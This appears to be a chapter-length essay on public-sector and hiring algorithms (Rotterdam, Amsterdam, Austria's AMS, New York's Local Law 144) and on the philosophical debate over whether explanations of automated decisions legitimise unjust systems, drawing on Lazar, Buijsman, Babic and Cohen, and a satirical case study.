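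Journalists later gained access to Rotterdam's model and its training data through freedom-of-information requests that took more than a year. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, recounts that city officials also sent them key information by accident. The reporters could then rebuild the system and test it, and they concluded that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

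Rotterdam paused the system in 2021, before the reporters published this investigation in March 2023. The investigation therefore did not cause the withdrawal, although the Pulitzer Center's later article on Amsterdam credits it with eventually forcing the city to suspend the system. The reporters' tests provided the first public measurement of the disparity and may have made it harder for the city to bring the model back.

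### New York's published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on publicity to influence private employers. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or choose staff for promotion must commission an independent audit every year, post the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the same ratio of selection rates as under the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, as long as it did not break other laws against discrimination.

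Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 13 notices to applicants and 18 audit reports, which means that fewer than 5 per cent had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not covered by it.

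The published reports are also of limited use to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says that researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports concluded that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Even an applicant who finds a report cannot tell from the selection rates whether the tool rejected qualified people from her group more often, or why it rejected her.

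The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and noted one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the city has promised to do better.

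None of this shows whether the law has changed who gets hired. The students recorded what employers had posted and what applicants would experience, and the Comptroller examined the work of city officials. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed the published audits, which is useful for judging their quality, but these come only from employers that chose to publish. If employers with poor ratios are more likely to decide that the law does not cover them, the published figures will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. To measure an effect on hiring, researchers would need selection rates from before and after an audit, and from employers that published nothing.

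### Who had the power to stop a system

| System | What people learned | Disparity measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | The public saw example weights; advisers saw each client's class and the reasons | Outsiders later found that young women were more often wrongly rated as having high chances | A regulator stopped the pilot; the AMS won in court but had abandoned the project |
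| Amsterdam | The public, benefit recipients and journalists saw the inputs; journalists also saw the model and group results | The city found gaps by sex and nationality, which reversed in the pilot | An elected politician ended the pilot; caseworkers resumed the work |
| Rotterdam | Auditors examined the system; journalists later got the model and data | Journalists found discrimination by ethnicity and gender | The city had already paused the model after the auditors' criticism |
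| New York | Some employers published selection rates | Audits compare rates by sex and race | Compliance appears low; the effect on hiring is unknown |

There is no record in any of these cases of an individual using an explanation to change a model. Austrian clients could discuss their class with an adviser and perhaps get it corrected, but the formula would have stayed the same for the next client. The Participation Council in Amsterdam was able to change the model's inputs because the city consulted it as a group during development, long before anyone received a decision.

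Statistics for each group had the clearest effect in Amsterdam, where the city had made equal treatment a condition of continuing. The official who read the results could end the project and would have had to defend it in public. In New York, an employer chooses the auditor, publishes the results and decides whether to keep the tool, and the law does not require it to act on a bad ratio. This difference probably matters more than the choice of statistic, but the two cities differ in many other ways. Amsterdam's Smart Check also did not work well, and a biased model that saved a lot of money might have been harder to stop.

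In the Austrian and Rotterdam cases, officials with legal or auditing powers had influence without having to prove that a particular group had suffered. A data protection authority could ban a system for lack of a legal basis, and Rotterdam's auditors could object to a risk of bias before anyone had measured it. The courts annulled the Austrian ban twice, but it still achieved its effect because the AMS gave up in the meantime. An agency could lose a fair and useful model in the same way.

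These four cases are well documented partly because something went wrong. A bank that quietly removes an input after several customers complain about the reasons given in their letters has no need to announce it, and journalists are unlikely to hear of it. Explanations to individuals may therefore achieve more than the public record suggests. The four cases also leave out agencies that never disclose anything. The French social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias, so there were no group results to request.

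Withdrawing a model also does not alone make decisions fairer. Amsterdam is the only one of the four known to have measured the human process for comparison, and its caseworkers were also biased. The AMS could have learned more by introducing AMAS in some regional offices before others and recording, in both groups of offices, which clients received support and later found work. That would have shown whether the model, the advisers or the explanations they gave affected women and migrants.

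## The argument that explanations legitimise unjust systems

Some critics argue that explanations can make an unjust system harder to change, because people who receive a reason for a decision are less likely to object to it.

"Legitimate" has two meanings in this debate. A bank's lending system is morally legitimate if the bank has a right to make lending decisions in this way, and socially legitimate if people believe it has that right. Critics who say that explanations legitimise a system are using the social sense. They mean that explanations lead people to accept the system, whether or not they should.

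### The steps of the argument

1. People are more willing to accept a decision when they receive a reason for it.
2. They can be just as willing when the system's decisions are unjust.
3. The organisation that runs the system chooses the explanation, and it benefits when people accept its decisions.
4. People who accept a decision are less likely to challenge the system behind it.
5. Explanations can therefore protect an unjust system from challenge.
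6. Nobody should protect an unjust system from challenge, so an explanation alone should not count as a safeguard.

The first four steps are empirical, although applying the second requires a moral judgement about which decisions are unjust. The fifth follows from the first four, and the sixth is a moral claim.

The evidence that giving people reasons makes them more accepting of decisions is mixed. In the hiring experiment about a rejected software developer, an innocent reason barely reduced blame, and an openly discriminatory one made the rejection seem less fair. There is stronger evidence that people's acceptance of a decision can be independent of whether it is just. In the loan experiment, participants did not rate a model as less fair when the explanation showed only a proxy for gender. Organisations have considerable choice over the explanations they give, although the law limits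 it.

The claim that people who accept a decision are less likely to challenge it has the least support. The experiments recorded ratings, blame and decisions, but not whether refused people complained, appealed or sued less often. Reasons can also help people who complain to win. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Without reasons, 100 complain and 10 win, because few can point to a mistake. With reasons, 60 complain and 30 win. The lender faces fewer complaints and corrects more of its mistakes, but 970 people remain wrongly refused and the model is unchanged.

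### A lethal scheme that meets every standard

The moral part of the argument is easiest to see in an extreme case. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) satirises the idea that an automated system is ethical if it is fair, accountable and transparent. It describes a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns elderly people into food. The company's algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social connections, picks out those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them.

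The researchers in the satire first audit the algorithm for demographic parity across 30 combinations of race and gender. It selects 44.6 per cent of white men who are not transgender, but under 4 per cent of each transgender or non-binary group. The company collects data on 3,000 more people and retrains the model, which then selects between 41 and 57 per cent of every group. White men who are not transgender have the same chance of death as before and everyone else has a higher one, so the average chance across the 30 groups rises from 9 to about 50 per cent.

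The proposal then adds measures for accountability and transparency. The drone lists every variable the algorithm considered and the person's score on each. The person has ten seconds to object, after which a human operator can confirm or reverse the decision. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them a replacement elderly person at a discount. Members of the public can also test the model on a website.

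Near the end, Keyes and colleagues drop some of the irony and present a critic's view. On this view, the researchers treated every problem as a fault in the data or the design, and never asked whether killing the elderly might be wrong in principle. By working with the company, they also made it look scientifically legitimate. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) extends the satire to language models that developers align with many different sets of human values. Its imaginary product serves societies that would kill the elderly as well as those that would kill women or immigrants.

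The satire shows that a system can meet these three standards and still be monstrous. It does not show that explanations make people accept such a system, and the company's focus groups dislike the scheme. Its most useful detail is the appeal, in which the operator will discuss whether the algorithm got a person's age or social value wrong but has no power to consider whether anyone should die for being old and lonely. Real appeals can have the same limit. A bank, for example, may correct an applicant's address without reconsidering its rule about addresses.

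### Visibility without power

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limits of transparency. One is that exposing a wrong changes little if exposure does not threaten the people responsible, or if nobody has the means to act on the information. Their example is the data broker industry, which has so far withstood calls for openness. Another limit is that transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. An organisation can also release so much material that the important part is hard to find.

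These limits suggest that a bank could escape challenge even if its explanations persuaded nobody. Ananny and Crawford warn that people who see corruption continue after its exposure may become cynical. They do not accept the system, but may stop objecting because they expect nothing to change. The remedy would be to give someone the power to act on what the explanations reveal, as the responsible official had in Amsterdam.

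### Insincere explanations and misplaced blame

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, the legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) call post-hoc explanation methods "insincere-by-design" because the explanation may not match what drove the decision. Several different explanations can also fit the same output. They argue that such an explanation often cannot guide a person's plans, reveal the actual reasons for the decision or show whether anyone deserves blame.

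The lack of uniqueness matters most for the legitimation argument. If one explanation method attributes a refusal to the applicant's debt and another to her neighbourhood, the lender can pick the one that causes it less trouble without inventing anything. Babic and Cohen prefer models that are simple enough to read. Unlike Rudin, they expect this to reduce accuracy in some high-stakes uses, such as medicine.

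Readable models would remove insincere explanations, but a true explanation can also legitimise injustice. The hypothetical lender that refuses everyone from one district always gives its real reason, and applicants may accept the rule if they consider the district a sensible criterion.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that a system that gives reasons can seem like an agent that acted on them, so people may blame the system instead of the company that built it. They may also blame the person the decision affects. If a bank tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, it can seem that she could have prevented the refusal. But she had no say in how the bank weighs debt, and she may be unable to pay off the $1,000.

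Companies can encourage both shifts because they decide what an explanation includes. Lima and colleagues connect this with "agency laundering", other researchers' term for avoiding responsibility for a questionable act by letting an algorithm carry it out. They say a company might also offer explanations voluntarily to make strict regulation seem unnecessary. They fear that tools meant to help workers prove discrimination will leave the burden of proof with people who neither control nor understand the system.

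Their argument draws on theories of blame and studies of how people judge machines. The later hiring experiment, by three of the same researchers, partly contradicts it, since people did not blame the system more when the reason given was discriminatory. It is still unclear whether applicants end up being blamed, because none of the reasons in that experiment told the applicant what to change.

### Who benefits from explanation research

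The choice of explanation begins in research, long before a bank buys any software. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) argue in *Making Power Explicable in AI* that research on explanation tools serves the people who build AI better than the people who use it or live with its decisions. They describe four cases, mostly from their own work with doctors.

One concern about explanation tools is their audience, since studies have found that developers often use them to debug their own models and that some researchers use them mainly to help get papers published. Another is their design, as many colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction. This can work for a photograph of a bee, but neurosurgeons looking at brain scans could not tell what the colours meant, and one said the maps were pretty but "didn't explain anything".

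The third case bears directly on legitimation. Researchers often judge an explanation by its plausibility, or how closely it resembles one a person would give. In a review of 181 papers, 62 used this test, more than used any other test. Jin and colleagues used it too, until a surgeon told them he was satisfied with the explanation for a prediction and trusted the prediction, even though it was wrong. If developers select explanation tools for plausibility, the tools will produce convincing reasons for bad decisions as well as good ones. Jin and colleagues compare this to rewarding auditors for favourable reports.

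In the last case, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with the help of a model that was right 88 per cent of the time. The model's predictions raised the surgeons' accuracy to about the same level, and adding explanations raised it no further. Jin and colleagues conclude that the explanations had the wrong aim, because they did not show the surgeons when the model was likely to be mistaken.

Jin and colleagues attribute all four cases to an imbalance of power in the structure of the field, not to bad individuals. Their evidence is clearer about who benefits than about why. Researchers may favour coloured images because these are easy to produce, and four cases centred on medical imaging cannot represent the whole field. But the point about plausibility does not depend on what caused the four cases. A bank that buys such a tool in good faith may still send its customers convincing reasons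 for wrong decisions.

### Explanations as self-defence

For a refused applicant, the alternative to an unjust system that explains its decisions is often an equally unjust system that tells her nothing. Critics tend to compare the explained system with a just one instead. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to defend one's own interests. According to Buijsman's summary of her view in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), people need to be able to present their interests, find their way through a system of rules towards their goals, and hold someone to account for mistakes or unfairness afterwards.

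Looking ahead, the applicant might learn that the bank counts a long credit history in her favour, and so keep an old account open. She might also look back and discover that the bank counted a debt she had already repaid. Both would be harder if the bank gave no reasons. Secrecy can therefore protect an unjust system at least as well as a reassuring explanation can, and the legitimation argument is no reason to prefer secrecy.

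The reply works only if the explanation is true and the applicant can use it. Babic and Cohen dispute that post-hoc explanations are true, and applicants differ greatly in how much time, money and knowledge they have to act on one. Vredenburgh's argument is therefore a reason to demand better explanations, and it gives little support to a company whose explanations nobody can check or act on.

### Explanations owed to the public

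In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar bases the duty to explain on the power that automated systems give the people who run them. The head of the company behind COMPAS, for example, could influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Lazar argues that power over others is normally permissible only if it has a justified aim, follows a proper procedure and is held by the right person. A proper procedure includes limits on the power, clear rules that treat like cases alike, and ways to challenge decisions and replace the people who make them.

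Lazar then argues that power exercised in secret cannot meet these standards. In Lazar's example, a town uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders a resident to pick up some litter. The stranger may be a constable but cannot prove it, so Lazar doubts that the order gives the resident any reason to obey. The town's attempt to create authority has therefore failed. More generally, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power are using it properly.

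On this view, organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person who received the decision. They don't have to explain every decision automatically, but they must be able to explain any decision on request. They must also disclose much more than a refusal letter contains, including the rules the system applies, the data behind it, how easily a small change would alter its decisions, and who was responsible for each part.

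Lazar's example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. It averaged people's income over time, so someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned about $500 a week all year and to have claimed benefits she wasn't entitled to. The government had no right to apply this rule. A letter about a single debt might have looked like a clerical error, but a class action revealed how the whole system worked and exposed the rule as unlawful.

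One objection to such a duty is that businesses that knew exactly how a search engine ranks pages could manipulate the ranking. Lazar accepts this and suggests that organisations could explain such systems to the public's representatives instead. Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since a patient would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, and doctors who usually want the same thing as their patients. A welfare office looking for debts may have neither.

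Lazar and the critics disagree less than it may seem. Lazar requires that people have a justified understanding, not just the feeling of one, so an explanation that only soothes them would not satisfy the duty. Logan-Nolan Industries could publish its entire code and still fail to meet the duty, because its aim is indefensible. The critics' account of what companies do with explanations is compatible with Lazar's account of what the powerful owe. A bank's letters, for example, could easily both confirm the critics' fears and fall short of Lazar's standard.

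### Two arguments from outcomes

Some philosophers think that explanations matter little as long as a system is accurate enough. Buijsman replies that concern for good outcomes is itself a reason to want explanations. An accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually decides how to act on the model's output.

In one experiment Buijsman cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without help, largely because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of the cases where they disagreed with the system. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Those helped by a system with 85 per cent accuracy did worse than those helped by one with 75 per cent accuracy, apparently because they put in less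 effort.

Buijsman admits that common explanation tools have done little to solve this problem. He thinks this shows that the tools fail to explain, since people who use them still cannot predict what the model will do. In a few studies, explanations designed for a particular task did reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. These results are promising, but the thesis is hard to test, because a supporter can always say that an explanation that did not help was not a real one.

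Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes over time. An applicant who knows which data the bank used can dispute a wrong figure, but she can't dispute the bank's reasoning unless she knows what it was. Developers also find it easier to prevent a mistake from recurring if they know what caused it.

Buijsman holds that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite these problems, concern for outcomes gives no reason to reject it. He recommends using opaque systems in supporting roles, so that a person can explain the final decision without relying on the model's output. For example, a bank might let such a system look for missing documents but not recommend refusals. This would reduce the bank's dependence on post-hoc explanations, but loan officers can also give reasons that sound respectable for unjust decisions.

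People want explanations so that they can judge whether decisions are fair, pursue their own goals and recognise wider social harm. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that this often requires reasons that are difficult or impossible to get from an opaque system. She proposes serving these aims by evaluating what the system does. One of her examples is the formula that calculated British pupils' grades during the pandemic. It took into account how well each school was expected to do, so pupils at underperforming schools got lower grades, and the results caused a public outcry.

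Evaluating outcomes avoids much of the legitimation problem. Refusal rates of 80 per cent for one group and 20 per cent for another are hard to disguise with a well-written letter. Evaluating outcomes would also have exposed the lethal scheme, which is objectionable because of its outcome. But New York City's hiring law, one of Taylor's examples of this approach, does not require employers to act on a bad result. A lender can also use statistics to legitimise its system by reporting only the criterion on which it does best. Outcome figures for thousands of people do not help one applicant discover that the bank has confused her with somebody else.

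### Two refusal letters as diagnoses

Fahimi and colleagues suggest treating an explanation as a diagnosis that should help people work out where an injustice comes from and who has to act. They borrow a distinction from the mathematician Paola Lopez. A system adds bias if inequality has distorted its data, so that the data misrepresent the people they describe. It mirrors injustice if the data are accurate but describe an unjust society. Their two invented refusal letters illustrate one problem each.

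| | Job application | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Telling reason in the letter | She attended an all-female college | She has no real-estate loan |
| What a reader must know to see the link with sex | Nothing more | Men have historically owned more property |
| Diagnosis | The system adds bias | The system mirrors injustice |
| Remedy | Correct or withdraw the system, or go to court | Change who owns property |

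In the job case, Fahimi and colleagues imagine that the company trained its system on mostly men's CVs, so it learned to associate men with success. A recruitment tool that Amazon later withdrew marked down CVs containing the word "women's" for much the same reason. Fahimi and colleagues propose adding more women's CVs to the training data. This may not be enough if managers also rated women unfairly in the past, because the new CVs would need ratings too.

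They link the two diagnoses to the philosopher Nancy Fraser's distinction between recognition and redistribution. The job applicant needs recognition, meaning the company has to acknowledge that it judged her by a stereotype. The loan applicant needs redistribution, because an accurate model will keep giving women lower scores until they own as much as men.

No one can tell from a letter alone which diagnosis is right. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and 800 of the women and 400 of the men have no real-estate loan. The lender's model estimates a 20 per cent risk of paying late for each of these 1,200 people, and the lender refuses them all. The table shows two possibilities for these applicants.

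| Would pay late | Women (800) | Men (400) | Everyone (1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the model mirrors society | 160 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 240 (20%) |
| If the model adds bias | 96 (12%) | 144 (36%) | 240 (20%) |

In the first row, the model estimates risk correctly for both sexes, and women are refused more often because fewer of them own property. In the second row, it overstates these women's risk by eight percentage points and understates the men's by 16. In both cases, the lender refuses 80 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, and every refused woman gets the same letter. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor needs repayment records by sex, including records of people like those the lender now refuses.

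Fahimi and colleagues concede that the distinction is not always clear, and that one could describe the hiring system as accurately reflecting a male-dominated industry. Such a description can also become an excuse, as the Austrian employment service's defence of its model showed. If a bank can say that its model is accurate and society is to blame, it can deflect complaints without anyone in particular having to answer them.

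Each refusal by the bank also helps to maintain the inequality that the model records because, as Fahimi and colleagues point out, people who already own assets get credit more easily, which helps them acquire more. They also think that discovering that a model reflects an existing injustice should make it possible to decide not to use the system at all. An accurate model may show which groups need help even if it is a bad way to decide who gets a loan.

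An explanation that reveals discrimination is useful only if someone can act on it, and a lawsuit takes money and time. Fahimi and colleagues therefore recommend making it easier for people to pass the explanations they receive to civil society organisations, which can combine many cases. Some organisations already collect reports of algorithmic discrimination.

### What rights to contest, correct and stop would change

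The legitimation argument is strongest when people receive explanations but cannot act on them. The company chooses reasons that sound sensible, the applicant cannot check them, and even someone who realises they are misleading cannot change the result. Rights to contest a decision, or to correct or stop the system, would each weaken the argument in a different way.

A right to contest lets the applicant challenge the bank's decision about her. It makes explanations more useful to her and riskier for the bank, because she can use a false or embarrassing reason as evidence against the bank. The right is enough if the bank misread her file, but it does not help much if the model overstates every woman's risk.

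A right to correct would allow a court, regulator or group of applicants to make the bank change the model. In the second row of the table, the bank would have to stop overestimating women's risk. The right would achieve little in the first row, where the predictions are already accurate. There, someone would need the power to make the bank use a different lending rule or stop using the system. Only a right to stop a system would help the people Logan-Nolan Industries hunts, because correcting the algorithm would make it better at finding lonely old people.

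Lazar considers the power to challenge decisions and replace those who make them part of what makes authority morally legitimate. If a community uses explanations to exercise that power, greater acceptance is no longer suspicious, since people may accept the system because they have checked it and could have ended it. The legitimation argument is then much weaker, although a majority that could stop a system may still tolerate one that harms a minority.

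Rights can also exist only on paper. A right to appeal can reassure people even if appeals almost never succeed, just as an explanation can reassure them even if it is false. The company in the satire is proud of its ten-second objection, which is a right to contest. Regulators could test for this by requiring organisations to publish how many people appealed, how many won, and how often a successful appeal changed the rule for everyone else.
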